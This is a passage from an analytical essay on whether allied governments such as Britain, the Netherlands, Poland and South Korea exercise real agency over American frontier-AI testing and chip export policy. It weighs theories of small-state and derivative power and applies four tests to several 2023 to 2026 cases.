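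The American debate became more specific in November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require outside testing and a wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. An ally could lobby on the details of such a law. Britain, for instance, might ask for its institute to count as an outside tester, which would give British testing a basis in American law that it now lacks. It is not yet clear whether any allied government has tried this in private. The British statements of September and October were not reactions to Amodei's plan, which came later.

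Washington also influences its allies' rules. In 2025 the United States and Britain signed a technology agreement that committed both to "pro-innovation" AI policies. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the agreement could shape British law for years. By August 2026 Narayan would say only that Britain would consider regulation if it came to seem useful.

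### Is Washington the main route?

The evidence does not show that lobbying Washington is the main way allies influence frontier AI. Britain tests American models because it built a capable institute and reached agreements with the companies. It had some American help, since the two governments planned at least one joint test under a 2024 agreement, according to IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI*. Lobbying restored Britain's access in October, but it could not have produced an institute worth giving access to. The Dutch effect on China's chip supply also came largely from the country's own actions, in this case its licensing decisions. Both allies lobbied to protect something they were already doing themselves.

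However, a single request from the White House interrupted British testing, although no law required the companies to comply. British testing needs both the companies' agreement and Washington's consent, so it makes little sense to ask which contributes more. An ally may therefore need to lobby Washington even if lobbying is a minor source of influence.

The EU relies more on its own law, which covers American developers that offer their models in Europe. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in July that this legislation was "not up for negotiation", even as an EU delegation was in the United States to arrange talks on frontier models and chips. European law is binding, unlike the British agreements, but a developer can avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe. An American order like the one of 12 June could also keep a model out, even against the developer's wishes. Japan's draft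 AI plan of June 2026 promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and directly with AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

Investment would make an ally less dependent on both Washington and the American companies, but the sums are small so far. Britain has a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers. At $30,000 a chip and an exchange rate of about $1.30 to the pound, the whole fund would buy some 22,000 chips, about a ninth of what a training run of 10^27 calculations might need, with nothing left for buildings or staff. Such a fund could still pay for smaller models that keep a hospital running if it loses access to an American one. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer that would benefit from such spending, told Axios that governments had concluded they would work with American technology where they could and "build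 around what we can't".

Testing currently looks like the most promising direct route to the laboratories, because it gives an allied government access to a model before release, when the developer can still change it. This ranking is provisional, and Mythos 5.1 offers one way to check it, since Anthropic gave that model to American organisations without a British test. If the institute later finds serious flaws in Mythos 5.1 of a kind it had been catching earlier in other models, that would suggest its tests make a difference, though one model would not settle the matter. The evidence to look for on regulation is a developer that adopts a European requirement in its American products too, and on lobbying, an American official's account of an order to a laboratory that changed because an ally asked.

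## Whether influence through an ally counts as agency

A state has agency to the extent that it can form its own aims and bring about outcomes because it chose them. Britain wanted early access to American models and regained it in October 2026, but only because the White House agreed. This is borrowed influence, which a state has only because a stronger ally acts on its request. Scholars of small states often treat it as a real form of power, but Canada's prime minister has argued that much of the apparent sovereignty in such relationships is a show.

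The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "agency", but it has practical consequences for a government with limited money and few diplomats. If a state can build up influence in Washington and rely on it, more lobbying may be a good investment. If Washington mostly grants what it was willing to grant anyway, the money would do more good at home.

### The case for counting it

In his 1971 article *The Big Influence of Small Allies*, the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to explain how weak allies influenced Washington. According to Long's *Small states, great power?* (2017), Keohane thought the openness of American foreign policy made this influence possible. Allied leaders could appeal to American missionary zeal or win over one part of the government that had its own reasons to help. Portugal, for instance, used its influence with branches of the American military to get resources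 and wider policy changes.

Long calls it derivative power when a small state gets a larger one to act in the small state's interests. He defines a small state as one that is weak within a particular relationship, so even Japan can count as small when it deals with the United States.

Long's account builds on the political theorist Robert Dahl, who held that A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl also asked where the power comes from, how A uses it, which kinds of behaviour it can change, and how much it raises the chance of a change. The last of these is close to what Brian Barry called decisiveness. Long argues that derivative power comes from a small state's relationship with a stronger one, and that the small state uses it by lobbying, by framing an issue to suit its ally, or by threatening to defect. It usually works only on specific issues,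 but its effect can be large because the stronger state has so many more resources.

A small state can succeed because it cares and knows more about the issue than its ally does. This explanation fits Poland, whose place in the diffusion rule mattered a great deal in Warsaw and little to most officials in Washington. It fits the Dutch case less well, because American officials have cared intensely about chipmaking machines in China since at least 2022.

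James's *Influencing the United States* updates Keohane's article from the junior ally's point of view and sorts the ally's tactics into bargaining, lobbying and bonding. Bonding can be political or institutional, and joining Pax Silica looks like an attempt at the institutional kind. James sees drawbacks as well as benefits in these tactics, and a junior ally should weigh both before using them.

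In *Agency*, the psychologist Bandura argues more broadly that people exercise agency in three ways: alone, together with others, and by proxy. Proxy agency means influencing others who have the resources, knowledge and means to bring about the outcome one wants. A patient who finds a good surgeon has done something about the illness, even though the surgeon performs the operation.

Bandura was describing people, who form intentions, plan ahead, regulate their own conduct and reflect on it. A government can do something similar through its cabinet, officials and parliament. The Dutch plan of November 2026 involved forethought, because it covered what ministers would do if the MATCH Act passed.

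A proxy must also act on someone's behalf, and this condition is harder to meet. A defendant's lawyer meets it, but a judge does not become the defendant's proxy by hearing a plea. In most of the disputes over chips and models, Washington decided the outcome, as a judge would, and it had usually raised the complaint too.

Bandura's idea works better when a small state gets a large one to act against someone else. Long gives the example of Colombia, whose ties with Washington helped it against its domestic opponents. The closest parallel in chip policy is the January 2023 understanding, because the US-led talks helped the Dutch and Japanese governments restrain each other's toolmakers. But neither government had started those talks for that purpose.

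### The case against counting it

In June 2026 the White House refused Britain an exemption from the ban on Anthropic's models, and in October it restored British testing. Britain lobbied both times, so lobbying alone can't explain the different results. If an ally succeeds only when its request suits Washington, its successes are evidence of American preferences more than of its own power.

Washington can also take back what it has granted. Samsung and SK Hynix had standing permission to equip their factories in China until the Commerce Department revoked it. Long quotes Annette Baker Fox's 1959 book on small states, which described their strength as "other-conditioned" and therefore unstable. She meant that it depended on relations between great powers, but the description also fits a permission that depends on an American department.

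Deciding what an argument is about is a less visible kind of power. Long cites older literature on this, including Steven Lukes's idea that power can shape what weaker actors believe their interests are. Between 2023 and 2024 the Netherlands argued with Washington about which machines to restrict, when, and who should issue the licences, but it did not publicly dispute the goal of keeping advanced chipmaking out of China. Dutch ministers may have adopted that goal through their own judgement of the risks, or they may have come to see Dutch security much as Washington described it.

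Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the best-known political statement of this view at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) argued that a country that negotiates only bilaterally with a dominant power negotiates from weakness, accepts what is offered, and competes with other countries to be the most accommodating. He called this "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination".

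Carney compared countries like Canada to a greengrocer described by the Czech dissident Václav Havel. The greengrocer puts a communist slogan in his window to avoid trouble, although he doesn't believe it. He said these countries had similarly praised a rules-based order while knowing that the strongest countries exempted themselves from it. Carney wanted middle powers to stop pretending, become less vulnerable at home, and form different coalitions for different issues. On AI, he said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so it wouldn't have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the largest cloud companies.

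Carney objects to countries dealing with Washington one at a time, not to all influence through an ally. He reaffirmed Canada's commitment to NATO in the same speech, and at the G7 summit five months later, Canada supported the idea of an American-led AI coalition.

The chip disputes lend some support to his claim that allies compete to be accommodating. The UAE promised investment, Singapore offered help with inspections, and either could make it harder for the next buyer to offer less. But Poland asked only for the same treatment as Germany, and the Netherlands and Japan negotiated with Washington at the same time.

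It is also unclear whether combining would work better. Long expects a great power to override a coalition of small states when its own fundamental interests are at stake, at least in the short term. Such coalitions do better at nudging other states or shaping questions on which other governments have no firm view, but American policy on China's chip factories is already very firm.

Some scholars are pessimistic about alliances with great powers. Robert Rothstein wrote in 1968 that an unequal alliance gives the weaker side little leverage. Jean-Marc Rickli (2008) argued that small European states have to choose between autonomy and influence through an alliance. Long thinks this is a false choice, because a small state may seek influence to restrain its ally and so protect its own autonomy. The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act is an attempt to do this, but it doesn't show that the strategy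 works.

Long may be too optimistic about states that depend on one supplier. A review in *India's World* of his 2022 book, *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*, finds that the book does not fully engage with economic dependence or entrenched hierarchies. Dependence is extreme in AI chips. Poland could not have responded to the diffusion rule by switching to an equally good supplier outside American control.

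### Constraint, persuasion and exemptions

One reply is that every state acts under constraint. When Washington restricted American toolmakers in October 2022, it needed Dutch and Japanese help to make the policy last, yet nobody concluded that the United States lacked agency. Keohane made a similar point in 1969, arguing that a book by David Vital set too high a standard for an independent foreign policy by looking for an unaligned small state that acted alone. Few European states would meet that standard today.

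Another reply is that persuading other people is an ordinary way to get things done. Lawfare's *America's Ally Problem* points out that the American system has many access points, including for foreigners. Allies use diasporas, think tanks, congressional lobbying and money. Lawfare considers Israel the most skilful, citing an aid bill that passed the Senate 79 to 18 despite large US protests against the war in Gaza. It adds that all allies seek influence in these ways, many of them nearly as well.

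If Nvidia exercises agency when it lobbies against a rule, Poland presumably does too. But American companies have protections that allies lack. Their employees and shareholders include American voters, and members of Congress want their factories and jobs. Polish voters could not remove the American officials who set Poland's cap. Polish lobbying is therefore easier to ignore, though it is still a form of agency.

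The harder question is whether these replies also cover an ally that only wins exemptions from rules made without it. Suppose a company in an allied country sells ten machines a year to China. Washington threatens to stop all ten sales, and the ally negotiates to keep seven. That is seven more than Washington threatened to allow, but three fewer than the year before. If Washington makes the same threat again and the ally again saves 70% of the sales, about five remain. Ministers could truthfully report two successful negotiations, although the company's sales would have roughly halved.

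Most allied successes since 2023 follow this pattern. The Dutch and Japanese exemption of December 2024, the Korean annual licences and the return of British testing each gave an ally relief from a restriction that Washington had threatened or imposed. None left the ally clearly better off than before the dispute.

Relief can still be an achievement. Keohane and Joseph Nye, in work that Long draws on, count the ability to resist pressure as power, along with the ability to change what others do. Carney said that sovereignty would increasingly rest on "the ability to withstand pressure". By that standard, the best Dutch result was to keep letting ASML service machines in China despite Washington's request to stop. But the Dutch government did this with its own licensing power, so it did not need Washington to grant a request.

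The two replies therefore only partly apply to an ally that wins exemptions. Such an ally can have agency over how a rule applies to it, provided its request changed the terms. It has much less agency over whether the rule exists, what the rule is for and when the next one arrives. To show agency over those matters, it would need to put its own proposal on the American agenda or stop a plan that Washington still wanted.

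### Four tests

It makes more sense to ask how much agency an ally had in a particular case than whether allies have agency at all. Four tests help answer the first question.

1. **Who set the aim?** An ally may adopt an American aim for good reasons of its own, so the date on which it adopted the aim doesn't settle the matter. It is more useful to ask whether the ally would keep pursuing the aim if Washington lost interest.
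2. **Did the ally's action make a difference?** This is a question about probability, as it was for Dahl and Barry. A campaign that raises the chance of success from 5% to 20% makes a difference even if it fails, while an ally that gets what it wanted may have made none.
3. **Could the ally refuse?** A government must be able to say no at a cost it can bear, and its refusal must change what happens. A refusal that Washington can immediately bypass is worth little.
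4. **Does the gain survive a change of government in Washington?** A government that has to win the same concession from each new administration will find it hard to plan around.

The most important test is whether the ally made a difference to the outcome. If it made none, it had no agency over that outcome, however independent its aim was. The other tests show how far the ally's choice was its own and how much it can rely on the result.

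The durability test is the easiest to criticize. The ally still brought about a concession that lasts only a year, and governments often reverse their own policies. But Dutch voters can hold a Dutch government responsible for reversing a Dutch policy, while they can't hold an American president responsible for withdrawing a concession. Durability is probably best understood as a measure of how much an ally depends on Washington, which limits what the ally can do next even if it doesn't diminish what the ally has already done.

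| Case | Who set the aim? | Did the ally make a difference? | Could it refuse? | Does the gain survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch agreement, 2023 | Mostly Washington | Yes, on the terms | Yes, for a time | Partly |
| Diffusion rule, 2025 | The excluded allies and the EU | Probably very little | No | Not yet tested |
| South Korean factory permissions, 2025 | South Korean companies, probably with their government | Possibly | Hardly | No, they need annual renewal |
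| MATCH Act campaign, 2026 | The Netherlands, in response to Washington | Perhaps in April, not visibly since | In law, but with little effect | No secure gain yet |

### The Dutch agreement of 2023

The Netherlands did worst on the aim. Washington wanted to deny China advanced chipmaking, whereas the Dutch government had been willing to license an EUV machine before the Americans objected. The Dutch did add an aim of their own, which was to keep their country's technological lead. Someone who believes the Dutch ministers' security arguments would give the government more credit than the table does. Rutte saw classified intelligence, and a government that changes its mind because of new evidence is still using its own judgement. The public can't check that evidence, so this part of the assessment is uncertain.

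Dutch action clearly made a difference, because Washington needed controls on ASML's machines and had no rule in place to impose them. Long cites earlier research finding that a client state can win large concessions when it helps its patron achieve an important goal. The known concessions to the Dutch were modest: discretion about the agreement and perhaps the narrow scope of the rule that followed.

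The Netherlands' influence was also only partly borrowed. Long distinguishes derivative power from the power a state gets from a particular resource of its own, such as Panama's canal or a small country's gas. ASML is such a resource. The Netherlands mattered to Washington in 2023 because it could grant or refuse export licenses, and it could have used that power even without good contacts in the White House.

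The Dutch government could have refused the agreement, but probably not for long. Less than nine months after the January understanding, Washington brought some of ASML's older models under American law, and it might have done so sooner if the Dutch had refused. The Dutch choice therefore looks less free than it did in January. But even a temporary refusal would have mattered, because a few months of sales were worth a lot to ASML and its Chinese customers.

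The durability test gives a mixed result. The Netherlands lost its narrow limit on machines while Biden was still in office, so an election did not cause the loss. It recovered control of the licences for two older models in 2024, and that arrangement survived Trump's return, but the MATCH Act now threatens it.

### The diffusion rule

Poland's case is almost the reverse. Its aim was plainly its own, since nobody in Washington had asked it to demand equal treatment, and it got rid of the cap completely. But Poland was probably lucky, because Nvidia and the new administration wanted the rule gone anyway.

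Microsoft's president used Poland's complaint in his case against the tiers, which could be a reason to give Poland more credit. James includes indirect lobbying among an ally's tactics, and this could be an example, even if Poland did not plan it. But Microsoft's own, narrower proposal failed, and raising Poland's score much would require evidence that the complaint persuaded an official who was still undecided.

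Poland had no useful way to refuse the cap. The chips it wanted came from American companies that had to obey American law, so the cap applied whether or not Poland agreed to it. Poland could have declined the optional agreement that would have doubled the cap, but that would only have left it with fewer chips.

The withdrawal resulted from a change of government, and the government has not changed again since. The formal repeal in November 2026 is more secure than a promise not to enforce the rule, but a later administration could still write a similar one. Even under the same president, the Commerce Department's draft of February 2026 would have again required licences for most exports.

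### The South Korean permissions

In the South Korean case, it is unclear whether the government or the companies exercised the influence. Samsung and SK Hynix wanted to keep their Chinese factories running, and no public account shows exactly what the South Korean government asked for. If states and companies are separate actors, one could view the outcome as a deal between Washington and two firms, with Seoul only relaying messages. But governments often adopt the aims of important domestic industries, as the Dutch government does with ASML. The aim counts as South Korea's if its government would have defended it against the companies' competitors and critics at home. The government probably would have, since so much of the economy depends on memory chips.

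The "possibly" in the table is cautious because the Commerce Department itself proposed the annual licence, and American toolmakers also wanted the factories to stay open. Minutes of the talks showing that South Korea asked for a single yearly review would justify a firmer judgement, as would evidence that the department had first planned to refuse everything.

South Korea could hardly refuse the annual licence, because the factories would then have needed a separate approval for each shipment of American equipment. It could have threatened to restrict memory exports, since its companies make most of the world's DRAM and American AI developers need their memory. Long notes that a resource has little effect on other states until somebody uses it for a specific purpose. But restricting exports would have hurt South Korea's largest companies and invited American tariffs, so the threat may never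 have been credible. Washington may still have moderated its demands without being threatened, because it knew that American developers depended on Korean memory. That would be real influence, but it would be hard to find in any public record.

Durability is much easier to judge. The first annual licences cover only 2026, so South Korea needs American approval every December, whoever is president.

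### The MATCH Act campaign

This time the Dutch government is defending a principle of its own, that each country should set its own export rules. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that measures reaching across borders "run counter to this principle", as Stanciuc reported. According to Nieuws.nl, the Dutch parliament's letter accused Congress of replacing partnership with coercion and called the semiconductor industry the clearest case of the two sides' dependence on each other. The Dutch position is more independent than it was in 2023, when the Dutch and US governments shared a goal and argued about terms. But the campaign is still a reaction, since the Netherlands would have had no reason to start it without the bill.

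The milder treatment of servicing in April 2026 is still the best evidence that allies made a difference, although the sponsors may have had domestic reasons for it. The public campaign since November has had no visible effect, and events beyond Dutch control have made it harder. Stanciuc reports that the bill gained support in Washington after press reports about links between Nvidia's former chief executive and a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China.

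One unsuccessful month is not enough to conclude that the Netherlands lacks agency. Agency is a capacity, and people who vote for a losing candidate have still acted. The campaign may have improved the odds of a milder text without making one likely. Several such failures in a row would be stronger evidence that the capacity was small.

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risks to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If it became law, Dutch officials could keep issuing licences, but the Commerce Department would then apply American controls to the machines and could stop suppliers from sending ASML the parts. So the Netherlands could refuse to carry out the policy but not prevent it. Trade minister Sjoerdsma seems to recognise this. He told parliament that ASML might be unable to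 do business in China at all, and the cabinet is preparing for the bill to pass, according to Quell.

Refusal is probably so difficult because ASML depends on American components, not because of money. Losing its sales in China, a minority of the total, would hurt the company, but it would survive. ASML reported record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier.

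European support could make a refusal more effective if the EU threatened a countermeasure that Congress feared. Here the Netherlands is doing roughly what Carney recommended, although it began its public effort only weeks before the expected vote. The EU would have to name a specific measure and convince Congress that it would accept the consequences. Until it does, the table's low score for refusal seems right.

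Any concession that reaches the final text could last longer than those in the other cases. If the president signed the bill at the end of 2026 and it kept its five-year limit, it would expire at the end of 2031, almost three years into the next presidential term. A new administration could not repeal a clause on servicing, or the clauses the Netherlands dislikes, by issuing a regulation, as it could with the diffusion rule. Officials would still decide each year whether Dutch controls were good enough, so the Dutch government would have to keep lobbying them even if it had persuaded Congress.
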